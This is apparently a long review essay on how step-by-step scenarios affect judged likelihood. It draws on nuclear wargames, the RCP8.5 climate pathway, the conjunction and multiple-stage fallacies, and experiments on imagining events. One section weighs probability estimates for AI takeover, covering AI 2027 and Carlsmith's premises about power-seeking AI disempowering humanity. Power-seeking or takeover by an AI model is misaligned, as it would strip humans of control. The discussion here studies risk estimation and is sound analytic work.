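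1. What did Soviet leaders want, and why would nuclear weapons get it for them better than other means?
2. What had changed so much that they would abandon a long-standing practice of not using the weapons?
3. Who would give the order, and after what deliberation?
4. What sort of world did they expect to face afterwards?

Few supporters had tried to answer even the first question. Teller was unusually specific in 1975, when he listed aims that included American acceptance of a Russian sphere of influence over the whole eastern hemisphere. But neither he nor anyone else explained how killing millions of Americans would bring this about.

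Kahn's defence that real events can seem implausible until they happen also applies here. His example was the outbreak of the First World War, which seemed too implausible when his colleagues wrote it up as a scenario at his request. Michaels replies that nuclear states have been through dozens of wars and crises since 1945 without using the weapons, so a scenario writer has to explain what is different this time. That seems a fair demand, but the record is less reassuring than it looks. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at "between one in three and even", and a writer in 1962 might easily have met all four of Michaels's conditions.

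The case supports normalisation in the sense of legitimacy, because for more than a decade officials treated the first strike as a serious basis for buying weapons. It is much weaker evidence that people came to think a first strike more likely. Harold Brown, another former defence secretary, said he had always found the scenario hard to believe, but that "it was something that had to be considered". His remark suggests that institutions can plan around an event for years while some of the people in charge doubt it will ever happen. Others may have believed in it, or found it useful. Michaels's documents show people using the scenario to argue for missiles, but can't show whether the missiles would have had support without it.

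Using the scenario also did not imply tolerance of nuclear war. Carl Sagan and other scientists used the same first-strike scenario to publicise "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet.

### Restraint in wargames

Wargames come closer to showing what officials would do. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses declassified records of 26 games, held between 1958 and 1972, in which senior American officials had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In some games, the opponent had no nuclear weapons. Players tended to avoid using nuclear weapons, and they explained why in long discussions after the games.

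Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, lists the reasons players gave for not using nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation or escalation came up in 12 games, the weapons' lack of military usefulness in nine, and damage to reputation in eight. The danger of setting a precedent appeared in only one record, and ethics in two or three (the review gives both figures). Ludvik considers about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable and complains that many of the crises are barely described. For instance, players' restraint in a "Poland crisis" would be unsurprising if the crisis involved only Soviet troops putting down a revolt.

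The designers of at least one game, DETEX, tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and risk-free as possible, but the players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks. Thomas Schelling ran games during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and, according to Michaels, found it extremely difficult to write a believable story in which the two sides reached nuclear war step by step without doing foolish things. Carl Kaysen, one of the players, recalled that whatever Schelling did as controller, "we damped it down". Michaels adds that when players did use nuclear weapons, the designers had often stretched the plot to suit their clients.

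Schelling's experience suggests that working through the steps can make an outcome seem less likely, because when other people play the characters, they keep finding ways to stop escalating. A writer who controls every character can instead move both sides up Kahn's escalation ladder at will.

None of this directly tests whether rehearsal weakened restraint. A researcher would have to follow the same players through several games to see whether they became readier to use nuclear weapons. The closest evidence in Pauly's study is a comparison between the officials and undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s. The officials were much more cautious, although they had presumably spent far more time thinking about nuclear war. If such work steadily wore down people's inhibitions, we would expect the opposite. But the officials were also older and used to responsibility,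 and governments may promote cautious people. The comparison is therefore evidence against a large effect of exposure, but it can't rule out a small one.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes rival games at RAND in the early 1950s, in which the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists held back. Both groups worked on nuclear war for the same employer, so exposure to the subject is unlikely to explain the difference. Their training or the way each group built its games seems a more likely cause. In the Proud Prophet games of 1983, whose players included the defence secretary, the war escalated much faster than the players expected, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024), which draws on a *New York Times* article. Players therefore did not always show restraint, though such an unpleasant surprise might well leave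 them more worried about nuclear war.

The games are consistent with Cohn's account, even though players who spoke the strategists' language still refused to use nuclear weapons. Cohn described a loss of fear and moral attention, and she never claimed that her colleagues were eager to attack. The reasons players gave, such as retaliation and military usefulness, are easy to discuss in that language, so players could decide against a nuclear strike without thinking about the victims.

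Ludvik takes the scarcity of ethical talk as a sign that most policymakers did not share a moral taboo on nuclear use. Cohn's failed experiment with plain English suggests another explanation. If moral language makes an official sound unprofessional, an official with moral objections may well talk about retaliation instead. We can't tell from the transcripts which explanation is right. They are evidence against growing acceptance of nuclear use in players' decisions, but they contain little about whether the players had stopped feeling horror.

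### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is one of four pathways of greenhouse gas concentrations up to 2100 that climate modellers adopted around 2011. The 8.5 stands for the extra heating at the end of the century, in watts per square metre. The scenario is extreme but hardly step-by-step, since it is mainly a set of numbers to feed into climate models.

RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) explains that the IPCC wanted pathways that spanned the published literature. The modellers had no time to build new scenarios, so they picked representative pathways for immediate use and left the social and economic stories for later. Hausfather, Peters and Forster write in *On the death of RCP8.5* that RCP8.5, the high-end pathway, sat at around the 90th percentile of the available "baseline" scenarios, which include no further effort to address climate change. In RCP8.5, coal use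 grows fivefold by 2100 and carbon dioxide emissions triple. Other baselines, which the three consider equally plausible, had far lower emissions.

Many people came to present RCP8.5 as the most likely "business as usual" future. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The label had some basis, because RCP8.5 did describe a world without new climate policy, and global emissions had just risen by 30 percent in a decade. But it was only one of many possible futures without new policy. When a graph labels a single line "business as usual", readers will naturally assume the world is on that path.

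In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome.

Some scientists defended the pathway. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, argued that total past and expected emissions up to 2050 were closer to RCP8.5 than to the other pathways of its generation. This is a reasonable case for using it to study the next few decades, but a match up to 2050 does little to support a tripling of emissions by 2100. The climate scientist Michael Mann (2020) also objected to the commentary. In *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, he linked it to Hausfather's earlier argument that business as usual would bring only about 3°C of warming, when the range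 usually cited from IPCC projections was 3 to 5°C. Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* grants that such high emissions are unlikely but defends RCP8.5 as a tool for modelling climate impacts, especially local ones.

In 2021, Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that the "business-as-usual" description of RCP8.5 "remains 100% accurate" (quoted in Pielke, 2026, *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*). The IPCC rejected that description in its report the following year. It called high-end scenarios very useful for exploring risks but said that nobody should present them as typical business-as-usual projections (quoted in Climate Matters, *RCP-8.5*).

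Of the four cases, this is the clearest evidence that experts changed how likely they judged an extreme outcome to be, at least in what they wrote. Surveys of climate scientists would be better evidence of what they privately believed. There is no sign that they came to accept the outcome, since people generally cited RCP8.5 as a reason to cut emissions. A misleading name and years of routine use seem to have been enough to change the judged likelihood, without a vivid story.

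*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, published by Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues in April 2026, sets out the scenarios that will inform the next IPCC assessment. Van Vuuren and colleagues judged that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's direct successor "have become implausible", because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. Roger Pielke, a long-standing critic, went too far in taking this as an admission that researchers had been studying "impossible futures", because the paper defines a plausible scenario as one whose likelihood is not negligible and calls plausibility a subjective judgement. RealClimate treats the change as a routine update. Hausfather and colleagues hold that RCP8.5 was never likely, but that policy and technology have still lowered the warming they expect by 2100 by roughly 0.7°C.

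Politicians had also noticed the old label. In May 2025, a White House executive order cited the use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading government science. A year later, President Donald Trump said that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026, *Factcheck*) point out that the IPCC had made no such admission and does not develop or own the scenarios. Still, years of presenting a worst case as the expected one had made the attack easier.

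Hausfather's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) reports that the finished set has seven scenarios, with warming in 2100 ranging from 1.6°C to 3.3°C above pre-industrial levels, compared with 1.5°C to 4.7°C in the previous generation. These figures are central estimates, and the IAM Consortium's *Scenarios for CMIP7* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate is more sensitive than expected. The designers dropped the no-policy baselines and gave the scenarios plain names such as "high" and "low".

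The "medium" scenario, which assumes that current policies continue, reaches 2.9°C. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) quotes its designers as saying that nobody should consider it "most likely". But they give no probabilities for any of the seven scenarios, and a reader who wants to know where the world is heading will probably choose the middle one.

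## How a chain of steps affects probability

If a scenario gives no odds, a reader who wants them has to work them out from the steps. The arithmetic is simple, but people get it wrong in both directions. A story in which each step seems to follow from the last can seem far more likely than it is, while a sceptic who multiplies enough cautious estimates of each step's probability can make almost anything look impossible.

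### The chain rule

Suppose a scenario has five steps, A₁ to A₅. The probability that all of them happen is

P(A₁ and … and A₅) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × P(A₄ | A₁ to A₃) × P(A₅ | A₁ to A₄).

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(A₂ | A₁) is the probability of the second step given that the first has happened. The rule is exact and holds for any events.

If each of these five factors is 50 percent, the route has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If ten such routes could lead to the same catastrophe, and what happens on one doesn't affect the others, the chance of catastrophe is much higher. Each route has a probability of about 0.969 of not ending in catastrophe, so the probability that none of them does is 0.969¹⁰, or about 73 percent. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 27 percent. A critic who gives one story a 3 percent chance and a campaigner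 who gives the catastrophe a chance of about one in four can both be right.

People often make mistakes by using each step's probability on its own instead of its probability given that the earlier steps have happened. If, for example, a scenario has five steps, each may depend on how competent governments are. Say there is a 50 percent chance that governments are competent, in which case each step has a 10 percent chance of happening, and a 50 percent chance that they are incompetent, in which case each step has a 90 percent chance. Each step on its own then has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying these chances gives about 3 percent for all five steps. The correct probability is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30 percent. Once the first step has happened, the second has an 82 percent chance, because the first is evidence that governments are incompetent.

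An early step can also make later steps less likely. For example, an early accident might frighten governments into action. If that first step has a 50 percent chance and each of the other four then has only a 30 percent chance, the probability of the whole route falls to 0.4 percent.

When routes to catastrophe share a cause, the total chance of catastrophe is usually lower than it would be if they were independent. Ten independent routes with a 30 percent chance each would give a 97 percent chance of catastrophe. If all ten depend on the same governments, the figure is about 50 percent, because hardly any route reaches its end under competent governments. Similarly, a writer can produce ten five-step stories that differ only in the last step. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the chance that at least one of those stories happens is about 6 percent, compared with 27 percent for ten separate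 routes.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers several ways for AI to go badly and notes that a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, restricting powerful models to trusted users might prevent some disasters but concentrate power in fewer hands. The total risk would then fall by less than the probability of the disasters that the restriction prevented.

### The conjunction fallacy

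Adding an event to a story cannot make the story more probable. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), because B happens whenever A and B both happen. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed how readily people break this rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students had judged by resemblance, since Linda sounds much more like a feminist than like a bank teller.

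The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, so the researchers gave 75 others the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Of these, 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training helped, but 36 percent of a group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same error in a version of the test.

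Each step in a scenario is supposed to help cause the next, but Linda's politics did not cause her to work in a bank. Another of the experiments comes closer to this kind of causal link. It asked 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and 58 percent thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age described an unrelated Mr G. instead, the error rate fell to 29 percent. A believable connection between two details seems to make people much more likely to judge the pair more probable than one detail alone.

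Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and averaged 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations, and averaged 0.47 percent, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.) Students made a similar error about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people, giving 2.2 percent for such a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1 percent for one caused by a Californian earthquake.

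No forecaster saw both questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. Reading about the invasion may have led forecasters to overestimate the risk at 0.47 percent. It may also have reminded them of a real danger that the other group had overlooked, in which case 0.14 percent was too low. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people find it easier to judge how likely a break in relations would be if Russia invaded, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of both events happening.

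The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that such biases can disappear when the question is about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, is sympathetic to this approach but much less so to Gigerenzer's wish to discredit the original findings. If Gigerenzer is right, a reader might judge a scenario better by asking in how many of 1,000 possible futures every step would happen, though the answer would still be a guess because nobody can count futures.

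### Marcus on *AI 2027*

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, applied the Linda problem to *AI 2027*, whose darker ending has AI systems replacing humanity. His complaint was that people love vivid, concrete scenarios but are not so good at estimating probabilities from them. He then supposed that the story needed eight independent conditions, each with a 5 percent chance, and multiplied:

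0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 26 billion.

Marcus is surely right that events are very unlikely to follow the story exactly, on the dates it gives. A delay at any step would also delay the steps that depend on it. But his tiny number comes almost entirely from the 5 percent he assigns to each step, which he calls generous without deriving it. If each of the eight conditional probabilities were 50 percent, the result would be 0.4 percent, and if each were 80 percent, it would be 17 percent. Marcus also assumed for simplicity that the steps are independent, which fits *AI 2027* particularly poorly. In the story, each AI system helps to build the next, so success at one step is supposed to make success at the next more likely.

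The comparison with Linda is also a claim about readers, but Marcus reports no probability estimates from them. A reader would commit the conjunction fallacy only by judging the whole story more probable than some part of it, such as humanity losing control of AI by any route.

One reply to Marcus is that a single path can illustrate a class of outcomes without being probable itself. A road safety film may show a driver reading a text message, missing a red light and hitting a cyclist on a particular corner. Nobody expects that exact crash, but the film is still a fair warning about using a phone while driving. Tversky and Kahneman accept this use of scenarios because they think it can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main tool for judging probability.

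The reply works for the road safety film because we know from accident records that the class is large. Readers can't learn from a single AI scenario how many other routes lead to the same outcome, or how likely those routes are, so they need separate evidence. Marcus makes a related complaint, that *AI 2027* gives no estimates for alternative scenarios.

The reply is even weaker as a defence of a scenario's dates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is known for its pessimism about advanced AI, yet its *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls that scenario "unrealistically smooth" and assumes the scenario's writers knew this. Wars, tariffs, scandals and new laws will interrupt any neat sequence. Some surprises could speed up AI development, but MIRI argues that others could slow it down by more. If so, a smooth story will tend to put its events too early.

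### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named the opposite error the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone breaks an outcome into many stages, gives each a modest probability, multiplies them, and concludes that the outcome is very unlikely. His main objection, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), is that people fail to imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already happened. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's stage-by-stage estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the late stages using his existing view of Trump, instead of the view he would hold after watching Trump win the early ones.

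People may list a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it, and they tend to avoid extreme numbers. Small errors then compound quickly. If ten conditional probabilities are really 90 percent each, the outcome has a 35 percent chance, but someone who cautiously puts each at 70 percent will get less than 3 percent.

Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, found a recent example of the fallacy in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI risk by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, multiplied the probabilities of five failures (90, 30, 30, 40 and 80 percent) and got 2.6 percent. The blogger knew about the fallacy and replied that each figure was conditional on the earlier failures. Harms answered that saying so doesn't guarantee the figures were adjusted enough.

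The two middle figures of 30 percent suggest that Harms has a point. The first is the chance that ordinary training fails to make AI systems safe, and the second is the chance that more sophisticated methods then fail as well. If ordinary training failed, the problem would probably be harder than we had hoped, so the second figure might need to be higher. Raising it to 50 percent would increase the total to 4.3 percent, a noticeable change but one unlikely to make an optimist pessimistic.

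### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, provides a more careful test. It estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave his own quick estimates for the same premises. Each percentage below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

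| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| It is much harder to build systems that will not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
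| This goes on to disempower almost all of humanity permanently | 40% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith treated his numbers as tentative. With low and high inputs, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He also called the calculation a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. He said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases.

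Soares thinks the method pushes the answer down. He argues that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their answers drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between these figures. This gives Soares's argument some support, but somebody who was honestly unsure about each premise would produce the same pattern.

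Carlsmith had tried to guard against the problem with a three-premise version, which used 65, 35 and 20 percent and again gave about 5 percent. This is a weak check, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps. But Soares's figures for the three premises (85, 95 and 95 percent) give 77 percent, only eight points more than his figures for the six premises. He and Carlsmith are more than 60 points apart on either version. The number of steps therefore explains little of their disagreement, which is mostly about AI, especially how hard it will be to build safe systems.

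The fallacy may still have affected Carlsmith's estimate. In reply to Soares, he said he had been thinking about changing the fifth premise, because scenarios with a trillion dollars of damage and scenarios where humanity loses power may overlap more than he had allowed. Raising that premise's probability from 40 to 80 percent would double his total to about 10 percent.

Carlsmith also defended multiplying probabilities when an argument really needs several things to be true, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thinks a good breakdown shows how many separate uncertainties an argument contains, without adding any.

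### Are ruin scenarios disjunctive?

Soares has argued that AI could lead to ruin in many ways, while survival needs many things to go right. In an example from Soares, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these conditions have illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent. Moderate-looking probabilities can therefore produce a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if catastrophe requires every step to happen, or a 77.5 percent chance if survival requires every step.

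Carlsmith replied that survival does not require all three advantages. A less competent field might still solve an easy problem. Suppose humanity always survives with all three, and has a 30 percent chance otherwise. The probability of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46 percent, about twice the original 22.5 percent. The advantages are also likely to be correlated, as Soares accepts, because a society that handles one well will probably handle the others better too.

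People can overestimate a danger when they list many separate routes to it. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the reverse of underestimating a danger by breaking it into steps. If 20 independent routes to disaster each have a true probability of 1 percent, the total risk is 18 percent. Someone who puts each route at 5 percent because 1 percent sounds overconfident will get a total of 64 percent. Yearly risks accumulate in the same way as the risks in Kahn's recurring crises, and Harms warns that a casual estimate of 1 percent a year for superintelligent AI comes to 63 percent over a century.

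Calling ruin disjunctive therefore doesn't settle how likely it is. Soares needs to show that each failure on the list would be enough to cause disaster despite other safeguards. That takes the same evidence about AI and institutions that Carlsmith needs for his premises.

### When another step should lower confidence

A step should lower confidence in a story when it adds a condition that might not hold. In Jacobsen's nuclear war scenario, the decision to launch land-based missiles at North Korea makes the plot less probable, because the president could instead wait or fire from submarines. The missiles' flight over Russia barely lowers the probability further, because land-based missiles have to go that way. A critic who treated the launch decision and the flight path as separate 50 percent steps would count the same uncertainty twice.

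Describing an existing step in more detail should not change the total probability. If Carlsmith split his fifth premise into two equally likely parts, each would need a conditional probability of about 63 percent to keep the original 40 percent. Somebody who gave each part 40 percent would get 16 percent without learning anything new about AI. A simple test for a long argument is to estimate its probability again with fewer steps, ideally by asking somebody who has not seen the first estimates.

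A new step can also make a reader less confident in the story but more confident in its outcome. Before reading Jacobsen, somebody might think that a North Korean attack could never lead to war between the United States and Russia. Learning about the flight path gives them a reason to think such a war is more likely, even though the exact 72-minute sequence remains very unlikely. A reader who already knew about the flight path should not raise their estimate just because the story was vivid.

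## Experiments on imagining an event and judging it likely

A vivid story may make readers think an event is more likely even when the story contains no new evidence. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to picture an event and then judge how likely it is, and picturing it has usually raised their estimates. Participants mostly imagined elections, sports results and everyday mishaps rather than reading step-by-step catastrophe scenarios, so the results are only indirect evidence of how such scenarios affect readers.

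### Elections, arrests and an illness

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's season record were no different.

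Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined result as well as picture it, and this made no further difference. This counts somewhat against the idea that a scenario persuades through its causal links. In the three-group comparison that a causal claim needs, the students who explained the result roughly correspond to the "steps" group and those who only pictured it to the "outcome only" group, and the difference between them was close to zero. But the test was weak, because if Carroll split the 97 students evenly, it would detect a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations only about half the time. Students asked only to picture Carter winning may also have thought of reasons on their own.

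In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter tested the effect of imagining events in one's own life. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. Imagining also affected behaviour, as homeowners who were asked to imagine watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) found that trying to imagine an illness made it seem more likely if it was easy to picture and less likely if it was hard to picture. The end of civilisation is hard to picture, so somebody who tries and fails may conclude that it will not happen. A writer like Jacobsen instead describes a phone call, a missile launch and a frightened president, which are much easier to picture.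 A step-by-step scenario might therefore make a catastrophe seem more likely because it is easy to visualise, whether or not its causal argument is sound.

### Imagining the same event again

Someone who follows nuclear policy or AI risk will read about similar disasters many times. Anderson (1983) found that the more often people imagined doing something, such as donating blood, the more they expected to do it. But Anderson had told participants not to imagine exactly the same event twice. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) tested the effect of imagining the same event repeatedly.

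Thirty students listed familiar people, places and objects, and the researchers combined the lists at random. A week later, the students had 12.5 seconds to imagine each of 90 future events, each involving one person, place and object. They had to imagine a third of the events as positive, a third as negative and a third as neutral. The next day they imagined half of the events three more times, took a ten-minute break, then imagined all 90 again and rated how plausible each one was from 1 to 5. By then they had imagined each event either once or four times that day.

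Szpunar, Jing and colleagues (2015), in *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, used nearly the same procedure with 22 people in a brain scanner. The table gives the average plausibility ratings from both experiments.

| Type of event | Szpunar and Schacter: once | Four times | Szpunar and colleagues: once | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
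| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 | 2.39 | 2.67 |
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 | 2.72 | 3.04 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 | 2.69 | 3.08 |

In 2013 the rise was large for negative events (0.89 standard deviations) and positive ones (0.72), but the rise for neutral events was so small that it could have been due to chance. In 2015 all three types rose by similar amounts, and the overall average increased from 2.60 to 2.93. The same research group therefore replicated the basic effect of repetition, but not the earlier finding that the effect depends on the event being emotional.

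Even after four repetitions, the ratings were only around the middle of the scale. In the first experiment, participants initially rated negative events less plausible than neutral ones, but ended up rating them equally plausible. Repetition therefore seems to have removed some initial doubt without convincing participants that the events would happen. The events were also minor. For example, one participant imagined lending a phone to a friend, who dropped and broke it.

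In the 2013 ratings, students found negative events slightly more arousing after four repetitions than after one (2.85 against 2.53 on a five-point scale). Their emotional response rose along with judged plausibility, whereas critics of catastrophe scenarios often fear that people will come to expect disaster and stop minding. In the second experiment, however, scans showed that activity in the pulvinar, a region involved in processing unpleasant things, fell for repeated negative events, which may be a sign of habituation. This result passed only a lenient statistical threshold, and Szpunar and colleagues could not say whether the participants felt less or simply found the events easier to imagine.

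### Ease, explanation and the focal hypothesis

Carroll and, separately, Sherman's group explained their results by the availability heuristic, Tversky and Kahneman's term for judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Szpunar and Schacter found some support for this. Students whose imagining became easier with repetition also tended to show a larger rise in plausibility (a correlation of 0.42). The correlation was similar for detail (0.38) and higher for arousal (0.59). A sample of 30 students is too small to rank these correlations reliably, and none of them establishes what caused the rise.

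In 1991, Derek Koehler proposed a rival account based more on reasoning. When people explain a possible outcome, he argued, they temporarily assume that it is true and then look at how well the evidence fits. Evidence that would have fitted another outcome equally well then seems to support the one they are explaining. In a 1983 experiment on a football game, people who explained one result thought it more likely than did people who explained the opposite result. In 1984, Hoch asked people for reasons why an event might and might not happen, and whichever side they considered first had more influence on their judgement.

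Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, found that people overestimate how likely an outcome is even when they are not asked to explain it. They gave 30 students pairs of words and asked what percentage of people would respond to the first word with the second. Every student overestimated. Their estimates averaged 49.6 percent, while the correct figures, taken from surveys of word associations, averaged 9.4 percent.

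People made much larger errors when the words were connected. For pairs that nobody in the surveys had produced, the average estimate was about 8 percent. For weakly connected pairs, it was about 62 percent, against a correct figure of 4.4 percent. For strongly connected pairs, it was about 79 percent, against 23.9 percent. Once people saw a link between the words, they gave a high estimate and took little account of how strong the link was.

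Koriat and colleagues think that knowing the outcome draws attention to whatever in the starting condition would lead to it. A reader of a stepwise scenario is in a similar position at every step, because the text supplies both the condition and what happens next. If people overestimate each step, the errors multiply. Suppose that each of five steps has a 20 percent chance, given the steps before it, and a reader puts each at 40 percent. The true chance of all five happening is about 0.03 percent, but the reader's estimates imply about 1 percent, which is 32 times too high. Word association is very different from geopolitics, though, so there is no reason to expect errors of the same size there.

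### Unpacking

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a more general account. They argued that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their model, the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A), the "support" for A, is the strength of the evidence that a person can bring to mind for that description. Unpacking A into specific ways it could happen, A₁ and A₂, tends to increase its support, so that s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

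Suppose a reader's support is 10 for "somebody uses a nuclear weapon in the next 20 years" and 90 for "nobody does". The judged probability of use is 10/100, or 10 percent. Somebody then splits the first description into a deliberate attack (support of 8) and an accident or misunderstanding (support of 9). The total support for use rises to 17 and the judged probability to 17/107, or about 16 percent, although the reader has learned nothing new. Unpacking the second description has the opposite effect. If a list of ways in which peace could last raises its support from 90 to 120, the probability falls to 17/137, or about 12 percent.

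Doctors judge a group of possible diagnoses more likely when some of them are named, and judge the alternatives less likely. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put an average of 50 percent on the last option. The others saw the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They put a total of 69 percent on those three and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities. That left less for the two original diagnoses, and gastroenteritis averaged 16 percent, compared with 31 percent in the first group.

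In another test, 52 experienced physicians each judged one of four possible futures for a heart attack patient:

- dying in hospital (14 percent)
- leaving hospital but dying within a year (26 percent)
- living between one and ten years (55 percent)
- living more than ten years (69 percent)

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the averages add up to 164 percent. When two groups of medical students judged only whether a similar patient would survive the hospital stay or die during it, their averages added up to 99 percent. People's estimates seem to be consistent for two complementary outcomes, but become inconsistent when they compare one specific outcome with a vague set of alternatives.

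The longer list of diagnoses may have reminded the doctors of real possibilities, as the invasion may have done for the forecasters in Istanbul. This explanation doesn't fit the heart attack case, because physicians already know that patients die at different times, and every group's estimate was higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. People might also take a question about a particular outcome as a hint that it is likely. To rule that out, Tversky and Koehler asked each participant what percentage of couples had as many children as the last digit of the participant's telephone number. The participants could see that the number was arbitrary, but their average answers for zero, one, two and three children alone added up to 145 percent.

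Unpacking can affect decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with fever and headache to 148 medical students. Twenty percent of those who read that the many possible diagnoses included sinusitis would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32 percent of those who read a list that also included several more serious conditions.

A stepwise scenario is only partly a case of unpacking, because the theory deals with alternative routes to an outcome, not with successive steps along one route. A single scenario makes one route explicit and leaves the others vague. Ten different scenarios that end in the same catastrophe are much closer to the lists in these experiments.

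### Detail that lowers an estimate

More detail does not always make an event seem more likely. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski compared general descriptions of events with equivalent ones that named an example, and their results went against support theory's prediction. They suspected that people think of a general category in terms of its typical members. Later work by Sloman and others found that naming a few examples from a category can make the category seem less likely. An outlandish story about how a war begins might therefore make readers more sceptical than the words "nuclear war" alone would.

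Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found similar drops in judged likelihood in six studies, especially when people would easily have thought of the details anyway. A longer description is harder to take in, and people seem to treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

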